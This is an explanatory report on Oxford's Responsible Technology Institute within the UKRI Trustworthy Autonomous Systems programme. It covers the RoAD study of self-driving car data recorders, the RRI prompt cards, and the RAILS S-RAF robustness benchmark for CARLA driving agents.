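# Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute in the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

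## The Hub, the institute and how they were connected

The Responsible Technology Institute (RTI) is a research group in the University of Oxford's Department of Computer Science that studies how to design and govern new technology with its effects on society in mind. From 2021 to 2024 the institute took part in the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme, a British public research effort on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and other machines that act with little human direction. Three other universities ran the TAS Hub, which coordinated the programme, and the institute worked from outside it. Institute staff led two projects, RoAD and RAILS, both largely about self-driving vehicles. Oxford also joined the programme's shared work on responsible innovation, the practice of planning research around its likely effects on people.

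### The programme and its Hub

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes much of the British government's research money, set up the programme in 2020. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) defined autonomous systems as technologies that sense their surroundings, learn from them and act on their own decisions, with little or no human control. Companies were already using such systems in controlled conditions. In a later funding call, UKRI (2021) was concerned that outside those conditions, among many people and many more variables, unexpected behaviour could do serious harm and turn the public against the technology.

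The programme therefore aimed for systems that were "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice", according to *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a page from Horizon Digital Economy Research, the Nottingham institute that took part in the Hub. A system can have one quality without the other, because people may refuse to use a safe machine or rely on a dangerous one. Engineers can work on safety by themselves, but public trust also depends on law, oversight and experience of the technology in use, so UKRI also wanted social scientists, lawyers and artists in the teams.

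The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI, managed the programme. The University of Southampton led the programme's central Hub with the University of Nottingham and King's College London. The Hub began work in September 2020 with three programmes, one for research, one for engaging with government, industry and the public, and one for training. Research groups around the Hub, called nodes, each studied one property of autonomous systems. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists six: functionality (Bristol), governance and regulation (Edinburgh), resilience (York), security (Lancaster), trust (Heriot-Watt) and verifiability (Leicester).

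UKRI put the cost of the whole programme at £33 million when the nodes were launched and at £33.7 million in February 2021. The Hub's share is less certain. The University of Southampton announced £12 million for the Hub in June 2020. In slides from March 2021, Middleton (2021), a Southampton computer scientist on the Hub's defence and security committee, gave £11.7 million for the Hub and £3 million for each node, over four years. Schneiders, a researcher at the Hub, gives a higher figure of £14,069,722 on a personal website, *Selected projects*, without a breakdown. The Hub probably started with about £12 million and may have ended with about £14 million.

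Part of that money went to teams elsewhere. Middleton's slides describe four routes. "Agile" projects were for the Hub's own universities and their partners, and "integrator" projects were for the wider network, including the nodes. A "grand challenges" scheme gathered research ideas from anywhere in the world. The practical route for a group outside the network was "pump-priming", small grants to start a line of research, for which any UK research organisation could apply. The Hub planned to spend up to £5 million on these over four years, in grants of £50,000 to £150,000, and expected to support between 25 and 80 projects.

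### The institute and its people

The institute began in the same month as the Hub. The University of Oxford's *Responsible Technology Institute* dates it from September 2020 and traces its seed funding to a gift that the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services made to the university that May. Amazon Web Services was later a partner in RAILS, alongside law firms, driving-software companies and civil society groups.

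Four of the institute's people appear repeatedly in the TAS work. Marina Jirotka, the director, is Professor of Human Centred Computing and had led responsible innovation work in earlier British research programmes, including one on quantum technology. Carolyn Ten Holter, the policy lead, has degrees in law and information science and wrote her doctorate on the responsible development of quantum computing. Pericle Salvini works on the ethics and law of human contact with robots, and had managed RoboLaw, a European project on regulating robotics that ran from 2012 to 2014. Lars Kunze, the technical lead, is a roboticist. During the TAS programme he was a lecturer at the Oxford Robotics Institute, in the Department of Engineering Science, which gave the Responsible Technology Institute access to people who build and test autonomous vehicles.

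There is no sign that any of the four held a formal post in the Hub. The brochure for the UKRI TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), a two-day event in London where the programme presented its results, lists the Hub's director, deputy director, research director and impact director, all from the three host universities. It lists Ten Holter, of Oxford, as a speaker on the transport panel. The brochure is not a full staff list, so one or more of the four may have sat on a minor committee.

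### From the ethical black box to RoAD

The question behind the institute's first TAS project came from research that the Hub did not fund. In 2017 Jirotka and Alan Winfield, a specialist in robot ethics, published *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, which RoboTIPS lists among the sources of its work in *Publications and useful links*. The paper proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store what the robot's sensors picked up and the relevant parts of its internal state. After an accident, an investigator could use this record to work out what the robot had detected, what it did next and possibly why. Without it, the investigator would have to rely on the damage, witnesses and any information the manufacturer chose to provide.

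RoboTIPS was an EPSRC fellowship under Jirotka, separate from the TAS programme, which EPSRC also backed. The RoboTIPS team set out to build an ethical black box for social robots, which are made to interact with people, and software to explain a robot's behaviour from the recorded data.

RoAD applied the idea to autonomous vehicles (AVs). According to the University of Oxford's *RoAD (Responsible AV Data)*, the team asked what a vehicle's recorder must store to be useful in a crash inquiry, and what ethical, legal and public objections recording would raise. A car is a harder case than a robot in a laboratory or a care home because it films people in the street who never agreed to it, and its records may be used to decide who pays for an injury or faces prosecution.

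Jirotka led the project. According to the Oxford Robotics Institute, Salvini and Kunze were responsible for using accident scenarios to work out which data a recorder needs. The team also included Ten Holter, Jo-Ann Pattinson of the University of Leeds, and Paul Luff of King's College London, which was one of the Hub's three host universities. Salvini moved to RoboTIPS in summer 2021, a few months after RoAD began.

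A pump-priming grant funded RoAD. Oxford does not publish the amount, but the scheme's limits put it between £50,000 and £150,000, enough for a year of exploratory work by a small team but not for a large programme of road trials.

### RAILS and the responsibility call

In RAILS (Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems), Kunze led a team from Oxford, Leeds, York and University College London that studied what happens to responsibility when a system, or the world around it, changes after deployment. The dates below come from Oxford's page for RoAD and the University of Oxford's *Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*.

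| Project | Start | End | Lead | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoAD | 1 April 2021 | 31 March 2022 | Marina Jirotka | Hub pump-priming grant |
| RAILS | 1 January 2022 | 30 June 2024 | Lars Kunze | TAS programme's responsibility call |

The Responsible Technology Institute's *Funding received for long-term autonomous systems project* describes RAILS as one of three winners of the Hub's responsibility call, but UKRI's call document shows that EPSRC ran the competition with the research councils for social science and for the arts and humanities. They offered £3 million for up to four grants of £400,000 to £700,000 each. Projects had to start on 1 January 2022 and last 30 months, which matches the dates of RAILS. The money so came from the TAS programme without passing through the Hub's small-grants scheme, although UKRI required every winner to work with the Hub and the nodes.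 In *AI & Taking Responsibility*, an episode of the Hub's podcast, Riley interviewed Kunze alongside the leaders of two other responsibility projects, Shannon Vallor and Ibrahim Habli.

It is fair to expect more from RAILS than from RoAD, because even the smallest grant available in the responsibility call was more than two and a half times the largest pump-priming award, and RAILS had two and a half years, compared with one year for RoAD.

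In the call, UKRI also said it wanted research on responsibility as a property of autonomous systems, meaning how to design a system so that people can trace who answers for its decisions and failures. It told applicants that it was not looking for more general methods of responsible research and innovation. Either can be achieved without the other. For example, a team might consult the public carefully and still build a car whose crashes nobody can explain. The institute's established expertise was in how researchers conduct their work, and RAILS had to combine that with work on a technical and legal problem.

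### Responsible innovation and AREA

Horizon Digital Economy Research's *TAS RRI* defines responsible innovation, which many British sources call responsible research and innovation (RRI), as doing research in a way that anticipates its effects on people and the environment. Teams have to anticipate these effects early, while they can still change their designs. Responsible innovation is broader than university ethical review, which usually covers only harm to a study's participants, because it includes effects on people who will never meet the researchers but may one day live with the product.

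EPSRC promotes a four-part version called AREA, which stands for anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Suppose engineers are developing a delivery robot that travels on pavements.

- **Anticipate:** they consider what might follow from its use, including effects nobody intends. The robot may block a wheelchair, or film people at their front doors.
- **Reflect:** they examine their own purposes and assumptions. Perhaps they have taken wide, empty pavements for granted because their test site has them.
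- **Engage:** they put these matters to wheelchair users, residents, shopkeepers and the local council, who may raise problems that the engineers missed.
- **Act:** they change the project in response, for example with a narrower body, a rule that the robot always gives way, or a decision to keep it out of certain streets.

The last step tests the other three, since a consultation that could not have changed the design is only publicity. AREA gives a team questions to consider but leaves it to decide whom to consult, how to weigh a resident's privacy against a customer's convenience, and how much change is enough.

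A project within the TAS programme helped researchers put such ideas into practice. Alan Chamberlain and Chris Greenhalgh of Nottingham led it, working with the universities of Oxford and Southampton, and its outputs included a set of prompt cards for research teams. Horizon mentions Oxford but not the institute in its description of the project. The link to the institute became clearer later, when Jirotka and Ten Holter formed a team with Chamberlain and two other Nottingham researchers who had worked on responsible innovation at the Hub, Virginia Portillo and Elvira Perez Vallejos.

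### After the programme

That team's new funder was Responsible AI UK, a £35 million UKRI programme that began on 1 May 2023, more than a year before RAILS ended. Responsible AI UK's *Vision to Reality* (2024) shows that the programme inherited two of its leaders from the Hub: Gopal Ramchurn, the Hub's director, became its chief executive, and Joel Fischer, the Hub's research director, took charge of its research.

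The institute's project there was RAKE (Responsible Innovation Advantage in Knowledge Exchange), which Jirotka led from 1 December 2023 to 30 November 2025. Its purpose was to bring responsible innovation from universities into companies. Responsible AI UK's *RAKE* mostly describes four months of work with Kainos, a digital services company of nearly 3,000 employees. The researchers first surveyed the company's delivery managers, who run software projects for clients, on what they understood by responsible innovation. After introductory workshops, the managers tried the TAS prompt cards in their ordinary client work for eight weeks and reported back weekly. The researchers surveyed them again on how the trial had gone and whether their views had changed. Kainos then held its own workshops to fit the cards into its development process.

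This is good evidence that a company found the cards worth trying for more than an afternoon, but it doesn't show whether they improved the software. Responsible AI UK's account includes no survey figures, no comparison with teams that worked without the cards, and no example of a product that changed because of them.

Kunze left his Oxford lectureship but remains a visiting fellow at the university and the institute's technical lead. UWE Bristol's *Professor Lars Kunze* lists him as Professor in Safety for Robotics and Autonomous Systems at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, part of the University of the West of England. There he won an Enterprise Fellowship from Responsible AI UK, a scheme that helps academics turn research into a business, for a project called PACER (ProActive Causal ExplaineR). He plans a cloud service that will read the event logs of autonomous systems, warn of safety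 problems before they cause an accident, and explain the causes of what happened. Responsible AI UK's announcement of the award links PACER to the belief that all autonomous systems should carry data recorders, as aircraft do. The idea of the ethical black box has thus moved from a robotics paper to a study of cars and then to a planned commercial product, though PACER belongs to UWE Bristol and is not a project of the institute.

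It is unclear whether the fellowship is still running in December 2026, because neither Responsible AI UK nor UWE Bristol gives PACER's start date. The scheme opened for applications in November 2024, and its fellowships last 12 to 18 months. Responsible AI UK does list a 2026 publication from the project, on software that learns the rules of a game by considering how events might have gone differently.

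The Responsible Technology Institute has continued past 30 September 2025, the end date on its Oxford project page. In 2026 it was advertising a workshop on responsible quantum computing, the field in which Ten Holter now works. Salvini has become an academic visitor.

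## Building responsible innovation into a study of self-driving car data

The RoAD team assumed that self-driving cars would sometimes crash, and asked what investigators would need afterwards. *Responsible innovation; responsible data. A case study in autonomous driving* (Ten Holter, Kunze and colleagues, 2022) compared the problem with aviation. Flying is inherently dangerous, but people accept it, partly because specialists find out what went wrong after an accident and the public trusts that the same thing won't happen again. Self-driving cars already record data as they drive, and the team thought investigators might be able to use it, although the recording wasn't designed for that.

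The researchers wanted to know who can get the data after an accident, what an investigator can learn from it, and whether it helps settle legal and insurance claims.

Access to the data matters in Britain because an insurer will make the first decision about whether a self-driving car or its user was at fault. *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes*, a law article, points out that a user who disputes the decision will need the vehicle's data and the expertise to interpret it.

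### What the recorders store

While RoAD was running, UN vehicle rules covered two kinds of data recorder. One of them, the event data recorder, keeps a brief record of how a vehicle was moving just before and during a crash, including its speed, steering and throttle use. It stores data only when triggered. *I can do anything with my AV data* (Pattinson, Ten Holter and colleagues, 2024) lists three of the triggers: a sudden change in velocity of more than 8 km/h, the firing of an airbag or similar restraint, and the activation of a device that protects people outside the car, such as a bonnet that springs up to cushion a pedestrian.

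The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) is always on. It records whether the software or the driver was in control by logging when the driving software started and stopped, when it asked the driver to take over, and when the driver overrode it. It also logs emergency manoeuvres, serious failures and any collision the car detects. The UN rules required it in cars with automated lane keeping, which could then drive themselves only in limited conditions such as slow motorway traffic.

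If a 1,500 kg self-driving car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 2.4 km/h. That is well below the event recorder's threshold, so the recorder may store nothing unless an airbag fires or the car has a pedestrian-protection device. The always-on system would record that the software was driving and, if the car detected it, the collision. But neither device had to store video, sound or location, so an investigator could not tell from them whether the cameras had picked up the pedestrian, whether the software had misclassified the person as something harmless, or whether the person had stepped out too late for any driver to stop. Manufacturers could record more, but the rules did not require them to keep it for investigators.

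The UN's vehicle standards forum went further on 24 June 2026, when it adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require vehicles to carry a data storage system, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In April, the working group on data recorders had agreed to require recorded images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, *ADS* (2026). That requirement may have changed, because experts amended the recording specifications again before the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). If it survived, investigators should at least be able to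 see where the pedestrian was.

Near misses are harder to capture, since a car that narrowly avoids someone may never trigger the recording. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, describes choosing a dataset that covers both near misses and collisions as a challenge. Regulators also haven't settled how the two recorders should work together. In February 2026 the working group postponed its decision on event recorders for driverless systems because they might record some of the same data as the always-on system, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

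### How the interviews changed the project

Ten Holter and colleagues planned their work around the AREA framework, including interviews and a public survey whose answers would inform the research. Every researcher on the project shared the responsible innovation work so that it did not become a separate strand.

The appendix to their paper lists 20 interview entries, one of which seems to cover two people. Six come from industry, including insurers and a vehicle manufacturer. Four are academics and four other professionals, among them an aviation lawyer and a former air accident investigator. Two come from policy bodies: the German transport ministry and a focus group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. The remaining four represent cyclists, pedestrians, horse riders and the police.

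The team's first list included pedestrian and cycling groups but not horse riders, and the researchers noticed the gap only after a public engagement event. They found little research on how horses and self-driving cars might affect each other. The omission matters for data recording because a horse can bolt from a car that never touches it, and a recorder triggered only by an impact would miss the accident. Regulators are still unsure how to treat animals. In May 2026, UN experts discussed a proposal to count them as road users, but some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. GlobalAutoRegs records that the experts postponed the question to a later meeting.

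After discussing their early findings, the researchers also interviewed a police vehicle specialist and the Law Commission of England and Wales, which was consulting on how to govern self-driving vehicles. They later included the manufacturer, which showed them how far the data cars currently record falls short of being useful in an accident investigation, and how much more a car would have to store.

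The interviews affected the technical work too. The team was designing dangerous situations for a driving simulator and had one from the start, the "Molly problem". In it, an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, and there are no witnesses. The Autonomous Driving Alliance and the Technical University of Munich devised the case as a counterpoint to the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about whom to harm when every choice harms someone. The Molly problem is about what the car does after a crash and what evidence it leaves, rather than the decision beforehand.

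ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021) describes a survey in which most respondents thought that a self-driving car should call the police, stop at the scene and record it. They also believed that such cars would do so, although no rule guaranteed it. Respondents were willing to pay for the necessary equipment, but less willing than their stated preferences suggested, so the market alone might not supply it.

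The RoAD team chose its other scenarios after analysing the interviews. It concluded that many policies and studies were neglecting near misses, and added a near collision to one of the simulations. This was useful because near misses can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. But the 2022 paper gives no results from running the scenarios and leaves open how to define a near collision. The team returned to the recorders in *What's missing from this picture?* (2024), which examines how useful existing regulations are for defining safety-critical scenarios and where they leave gaps.

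### What the public would accept

The team prepared its public survey in early 2022 and published the results in September 2024, nearly two and a half years after RoAD ended. Pattinson and colleagues recruited 317 people in the UK through the company Prolific.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Cars should record data that insurers can use to investigate accidents | 95% |
| The police should use the data after an incident involving the vehicle | 94% |
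| An independent safety body should receive all data on near misses | 69% |
| I would be comfortable as a cyclist near a car that records video | 66% |
| I would be comfortable as a passenger in one | 48% |
| Recording devices are a potential threat to privacy | 70% |

Respondents accepted a good deal of recording for safety but very little for other purposes. About three-quarters opposed commercial uses such as advertising, and 79% did not want cars to record conversations. While 85% would let manufacturers use anonymised personal data to improve their vehicles, only 34% would let them have everything. Respondents also wanted cars to record the behaviour of other road users, which the UN rules did not then require.

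These figures are a rough guide. The researchers call their study small and want to confirm its findings with a larger, more representative sample. Most respondents had probably never used a self-driving car, and it is easy to agree with recording when a question mentions accidents. In the notice inviting people to take part, the Responsible Technology Institute's *public survey on knowledge and opinions*, the team said it would look at whether views varied with age, gender, ethnicity, driving experience and type of road use. The published analysis, however, gives only overall totals for each question. For example, it reports that 53% would be comfortable near a recording car as a horse rider, but gives no separate figure for people who ride horses.

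People filmed by a security camera on a British street can use data protection law to ask for the footage. Ten Holter and colleagues found that nobody had yet established the legal status of video from self-driving cars, though they expected the law to treat it much like dashcam video.

A fuller record would help investigators but would intrude on more people and cost more to keep. The cars produce megabytes of data every second; at 10 megabytes a second, one car would generate 36 gigabytes an hour. Whoever stores the data must secure it, back it up and document who has handled it, so that a court can rely on it. The researchers came to consider the resulting carbon emissions only through the interviews, and did not estimate them.

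Saving only the seconds around an event would greatly reduce the problem, since 14 seconds of data at the same rate comes to 140 megabytes. CLEPA, the European association of car parts suppliers, still warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive data retention could needlessly inflate storage costs. Its members have a commercial interest in lighter rules, but reducing carbon emissions is also a reason to store less data.

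### Whether the approach improved the research

Ten Holter and colleagues recommended that projects required to include responsible innovation be assessed on how well they do so. They also called for research into the carbon impact of recording, sharing and storing vehicle data, and for projects to engage with policymakers, as RoAD did when it contributed its findings to the Law Commission's work.

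The first recommendation came from a weakness in RoAD. The researchers were confident that engagement had made their outcomes "substantively different", and the horse riders and the near-collision scenario, both changes that followed directly from talking to people, support them. But the project had no measure of success to show whether the outcomes were also better. The funding call did not suggest one, the funder did not require one, and the team did not choose one. The team also had nothing to compare the project with. An ordinary interview study might also have found the horse riders, because researchers often ask interviewees whom else they should talk to. The team accepted that with a different outlook it might have noticed other problems instead.

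RoAD could have set a modest test in advance, such as asking accident investigators whether they could answer more of their questions with data from the revised scenarios than with data from the Molly problem alone. The researchers kept a record of their responsible innovation decisions and planned to publish it, which would have helped outsiders judge, but Oxford's project page does not list it among RoAD's outputs.

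Other projects in the programme had the same difficulty. RoAD's paper was one of 12 in a journal issue about applying responsible innovation to autonomous systems. Its editors, Perez Vallejos, Dowthwaite and colleagues, concluded in *Reflections on Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS)* (2023) that it was still unclear whether anyone can or should monitor responsible innovation, and how to measure its effect on research. One reason to be cautious about scoring projects is that if funders counted interviews, teams would have an incentive to hold more of them, whether or not they changed anything as a result.

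Leonard and Tochia (2022), two Southampton sociologists from outside the institute, argued in *From episteme to techne* that many science projects treat responsible innovation as an add-on, with its own work package, and leave the rest of the research as it was. They drew on their own Hub research about industrial cleaners' attitudes to robots. They also objected that AREA, as EPSRC presents it, implies a fixed order of steps, when researchers need to keep revisiting their assumptions. RoAD does well on both points, since its interviews changed the simulations and the team went back several times to look for new interviewees.

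### The prompt cards

RoAD's team included specialists in responsible innovation, which many engineering projects lack. The Responsible Innovation Prompts and Practice Cards, which Kainos later tried, are for researchers who do not know where to start.

Nottingham led the development of the cards. *Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) Prompts and Practice Cards* (Portillo, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2023) has four authors, three from Nottingham and one, Ten Holter, from Oxford. Ten Holter is not among the named creators of the first major release, in August 2022, but is among those of the next one. Oxford also influenced the cards indirectly, because they follow AREA-Plus, an extended version of AREA from a 2017 paper with Jirotka as first author.

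AREA-Plus crosses the four AREA activities with four aspects of a project: its purpose, process, people and product. This makes a grid of 16 cells, and each card belongs to one of them. A card has a short title, questions to think about, and practical steps a team could take. The sustainability card, for instance, belongs where "anticipate" meets "product". It covers the kind of issue that RoAD's researchers noticed only after they started interviewing.

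Horizon Digital Economy Research's *RRI Prompts and Practice Cards* gives instructions for several exercises. In one, a 15-minute introduction, a group lays out the cards in a grid, picks a row or column, and discusses which card in it matters most to their work. If a card seems irrelevant, the instructions suggest asking whose problem it is.

A fuller self-assessment takes about an hour. The project team works with a "critical friend", someone who can question its assumptions. They lay out five extra category cards, headed "Can you agree", and place each of the other cards beside the category it fits best. One category is for quick wins, and another is for important matters where the team hasn't yet agreed what to do. The team then uses the steps suggested on the cards in those two groups to decide what to do next.

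The first release had 18 aspects in a grid of 16 cells. The designers put two cards in each of two cells because they feared that merging the cards would make people neglect a topic. "Socially desirable" shared a cell with "sustainable", and "training" shared one with "science education". Portillo and colleagues tried this version in twelve sessions, averaging 14 people each. Users generally found the cards clear and easy to handle, and first-year doctoral students said the cards had raised issues they had not considered in their own projects.

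Some users also complained that there should be 16 cards to match the grid. Some thought the title "Hard to reach" was inappropriate, the cards on training and research conduct were self-evident, and the one on science education was irrelevant. *Responsible Innovation (RI) Prompts and Practice Cards (version 3.1, June 2023)* (Greenhalgh, Craigon and colleagues, 2023) describes the revised set as covering four key activities and 16 aspects. The four activities are those of AREA, which had also structured the earlier set, so the main change was the smaller number of aspects. The designers also added instructions, suggested exercises, lists of possible stakeholders and a blank card for users' own concerns.

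Most trial sessions had a facilitator who knew the cards, so the instructions were meant to help teams use them on their own. An hour with the cards could still become the sort of add-on that Leonard and Tochia criticised, and Portillo and colleagues warn that using the cards does not complete a team's work on responsible innovation.

By October 2024 the project teams had distributed more than 300 printed decks in five countries and used the cards at over 50 events. *Responsible Innovation Prompt and Practice Cards* (Portillo, 2024) also reports preliminary results from a survey of users. All 61 people who had completed it by then responded positively to the cards. People who disliked the cards may not have replied, and the survey measured opinions of the cards, not their effect on research.

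Portillo credits the sessions with changing the direction of some publicly funded projects, but does not describe what any of them did differently. Many teams that won grants from Responsible AI UK had used the cards to prepare their proposals, but without figures for unsuccessful applicants, no one can tell whether the cards helped. The clearest sign of influence outside universities is that the BBC, a partner in the TAS programme, used the cards to develop its own responsible innovation toolkit.

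## Testing how self-driving software copes with faults and bad conditions

RoAD used simulated accidents to study what a self-driving car should record, and RAILS used simulation to test how well driving software copes with a dirty camera, a failed sensor or bad weather. *S-RAF* (Omeiza, Somaiya and colleagues, 2024) describes a robustness test that runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Five of the seven authors were at Oxford, including Kunze, Jirotka and Ten Holter. Omeiza and colleagues presented the paper at an artificial intelligence symposium in November 2024. They acknowledge support from the RAILS grant, Amazon Web Services and the Embodied AI Foundation, but not the Hub, so the paper's connection to the TAS programme is through RAILS.

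In May 2023 Kunze told Riley that RAILS was developing a "responsible AI index" to measure the sustainability, transparency and robustness of driving models. He hoped to build it into that year's CARLA challenge, a competition for driving software. The index seems to have become S-RAF, although S-RAF has separate "indicators" that are never combined into one number. It scores robustness but not transparency, and it measures sustainability by estimating the carbon dioxide emitted while the software runs. It leaves out the time spent training and retraining a model, which Kunze had also wanted to count.

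### The disturbances

S-RAF tests driving agents, software that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands. Omeiza and colleagues call an agent robust if it can sustain its performance, without collisions or traffic offences, despite environmental disturbances, noisy measurements and data drift. Data drift occurs when the world changes from what the agent's training data showed. Much of the earlier research on robustness dealt with attackers who alter an image pixel by pixel, whereas S-RAF deals with naturally occurring problems.

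The tester runs a trained agent along a route in CARLA to get a normal score. The agent then repeats the route with one kind of disturbance at a time.

For a blocked camera, the software lays a mask over the image. If I(x, y) is the brightness of the original pixel at position (x, y), the agent receives:

I′(x, y) = I(x, y) × (1 − M(x, y))

M is 1 where dirt or snow covers the lens and 0 elsewhere, so covered pixels turn black and the rest don't change. The same method removes part of the point cloud produced by the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The team simulated bad weather with CARLA's built-in conditions.

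Sensors can also develop faults. S-RAF imitates a faulty camera by scattering black and white pixels over the image, and a faulty lidar by removing the readings from some of its beams. It adds a random error between −N and N to the readings from satellite positioning, the motion sensor and the speedometer. If N were 3 km/h, the speedometer of a car travelling at 30 km/h might show anything from 27 to 33 km/h.

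The published formula for camera noise contains a mistake. It makes a pixel black with probability p, white with probability 1 − p, and leaves it unchanged "otherwise". The first two probabilities add up to 1, so no pixel would stay unchanged. With p at 0.05, the image would be 5% black and 95% white. Omeiza and colleagues describe the noise as sparse, which would mean something like 2% black, 2% white and 96% unchanged. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because one agent that relies on cameras kept almost half its score under this noise. The code is public, so anyone repeating the experiment can check it.

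The last group includes corner cases, such as debris on the road or a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and data drift, such as drivers becoming more aggressive or traffic signs fading.

Omeiza and colleagues do not give the values of p and N they used, or how much of the camera they covered, so readers can't tell whether an agent failed under a light smear of dirt or an almost completely blocked lens.

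### The scores

An agent's driving score is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by an infraction penalty. The penalty starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. The public competition based on S-RAF multiplies the penalty by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign, according to the CARLA RAI Challenge's *RAI Leaderboard*.

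Suppose an agent normally completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light. Its driving score is 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6. With a blocked camera, it completes 50%, hits one vehicle and runs two red lights, so its score is 50 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 14.7. Its robustness ratio is the blocked-camera score divided by the normal score, which is 0.44.

When a disturbance has several versions, such as three kinds of weather, S-RAF uses only the lowest score. It then averages the scores for all the disturbances to get the robustness driving score, which determines the ranking. If the agent in the example scored 30 in its worst weather and 33 with a faulty speedometer, its robustness driving score would be the average of 14.7, 30 and 33, or 25.9.

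S-RAF estimates emissions by multiplying the energy the agent's software uses by the carbon intensity of the local electricity supply. A computer drawing 0.5 kilowatts for six minutes uses 0.05 kilowatt-hours. If generating each kilowatt-hour emits 200 grams of carbon dioxide (again an illustrative figure), the run emits 10 grams. The estimate excludes the energy that moves the car.

### Three agents on one route

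Omeiza and colleagues tested three driving agents, LBC, NEAT and InterFuser, from the CARLA challenges of 2020, 2021 and 2022. Each was the highest-scoring agent of its year whose developers had published enough to reproduce it. Only InterFuser has lidar. All three drove a single complicated route with junctions and mixed traffic.

| Measure | LBC | NEAT | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving score | 12.5 | 19.5 | 54.4 |
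| Robustness driving score | 8.3 | 12.3 | 34.5 |
| Second score as a share of the first | 66% | 63% | 64% |
| Ratio: blocked camera | 0.241 | 0.145 | 0.932 |
| Ratio: camera noise | 0.472 | 0.001 | 0.239 |
| Ratio: blocked lidar | none fitted | none fitted | 0.290 |
| Ratio: faulty lidar | none fitted | none fitted | 0.804 |
| Ratio: worst weather | 0.216 | 0.723 | 0.239 |
| Ratio: satellite positioning error | 0.999 | 0.570 | 0.546 |
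| Ratio: motion sensor error | 0.693 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Ratio: speedometer error | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.668 |
| Ratio: data drift | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| Emissions per second, as printed (kg) | 0.0133 | 0.0206 | 0.0341 |

InterFuser came first with and without disturbances, and the authors conclude that robustness improved between 2020 and 2022. But the improvement was in overall driving, since all three agents kept roughly the same share of their normal score under disturbances, and the oldest kept slightly more than the others. InterFuser was also given two lidar tests that could not be run on the others. On the seven disturbances used for all three, it kept 66% of its normal score, the same as LBC.

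The ranking therefore mostly reflects how well each agent drives when nothing is wrong. Omeiza and colleagues give a related warning about LBC, whose ratios look good even though it completed only 28% of the route on average.

A developer can learn more from the separate ratios than from the ranking. Camera noise wiped out NEAT's score. InterFuser coped well with a blocked camera, perhaps because it could rely on its other sensors, but lost three-quarters of its score to camera noise. A ratio close to 1 is harder to interpret, since the agent may be coping with a bad sensor or may hardly use it. Seven of the 23 ratios are exactly 0.999 and none is higher. The software may cap the ratio, since an agent should sometimes, by chance, score better with a disturbance than without one.

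The emissions figures are printed in kilograms but are almost certainly in grams. At 0.2 kg per kilowatt-hour, InterFuser's printed figure would require about 610 kilowatts, far more than any computer in a car could draw. In grams, it would require about 610 watts, which is plausible for a powerful graphics card and its memory. The comparison between agents holds in either unit. InterFuser emitted 2.6 times as much per second as LBC, but only about 45% more per percentage point of the route completed, because it got further.

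### What a regulator could learn from it

S-RAF's main strength is that it tests the whole agent while it drives, so a mistake affects what the agent sees next. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed specially designed images in CARLA to make agents steer wrongly. The images fooled the machine-learning models inside NEAT and another agent, but other parts of the software overruled the bad steering predictions, so testing the models alone would have overstated the danger.

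However, the published experiment is too small to support a decision about any particular agent. Omeiza and colleagues do not report how many runs they made or whether they repeated any, and scores in CARLA vary by chance. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) evaluated InterFuser three times on 36 routes and got an average score of 47 with a standard deviation of 6. Scores on a single route would probably vary more. InterFuser's lead of 22 points in S-RAF is unlikely to be luck, but NEAT's lead of 4 points over LBC could be. Counting only the worst run increases the effect of chance, because a disturbance tested in three versions has three chances of an unlucky result.

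In the main CARLA competition, teams must complete 10 routes in two weather conditions, with five repetitions, according to the CARLA AD Leaderboard's *CARLA Autonomous Driving Challenge*.

A regulator would also need to know what an agent did to earn its score. Leaving aside any penalty for driving slowly, a car that loses its camera, pulls over safely after 42% of the route and stays there would score 42. So would a car that finishes the route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light. The first car does what most people would want, and arguably meets the paper's goal of agents that handle unforeseen events gracefully.

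Multiplying penalties can also make ending a run early score better than driving on and risking more offences. The organisers of the CARLA AD Leaderboard changed to a linear formula in March 2025 because entrants had discovered this. S-RAF uses the older formula. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) adds that the CARLA leaderboard does not separate test cases by how critical they are, so a total score may hide failures in the most dangerous ones.

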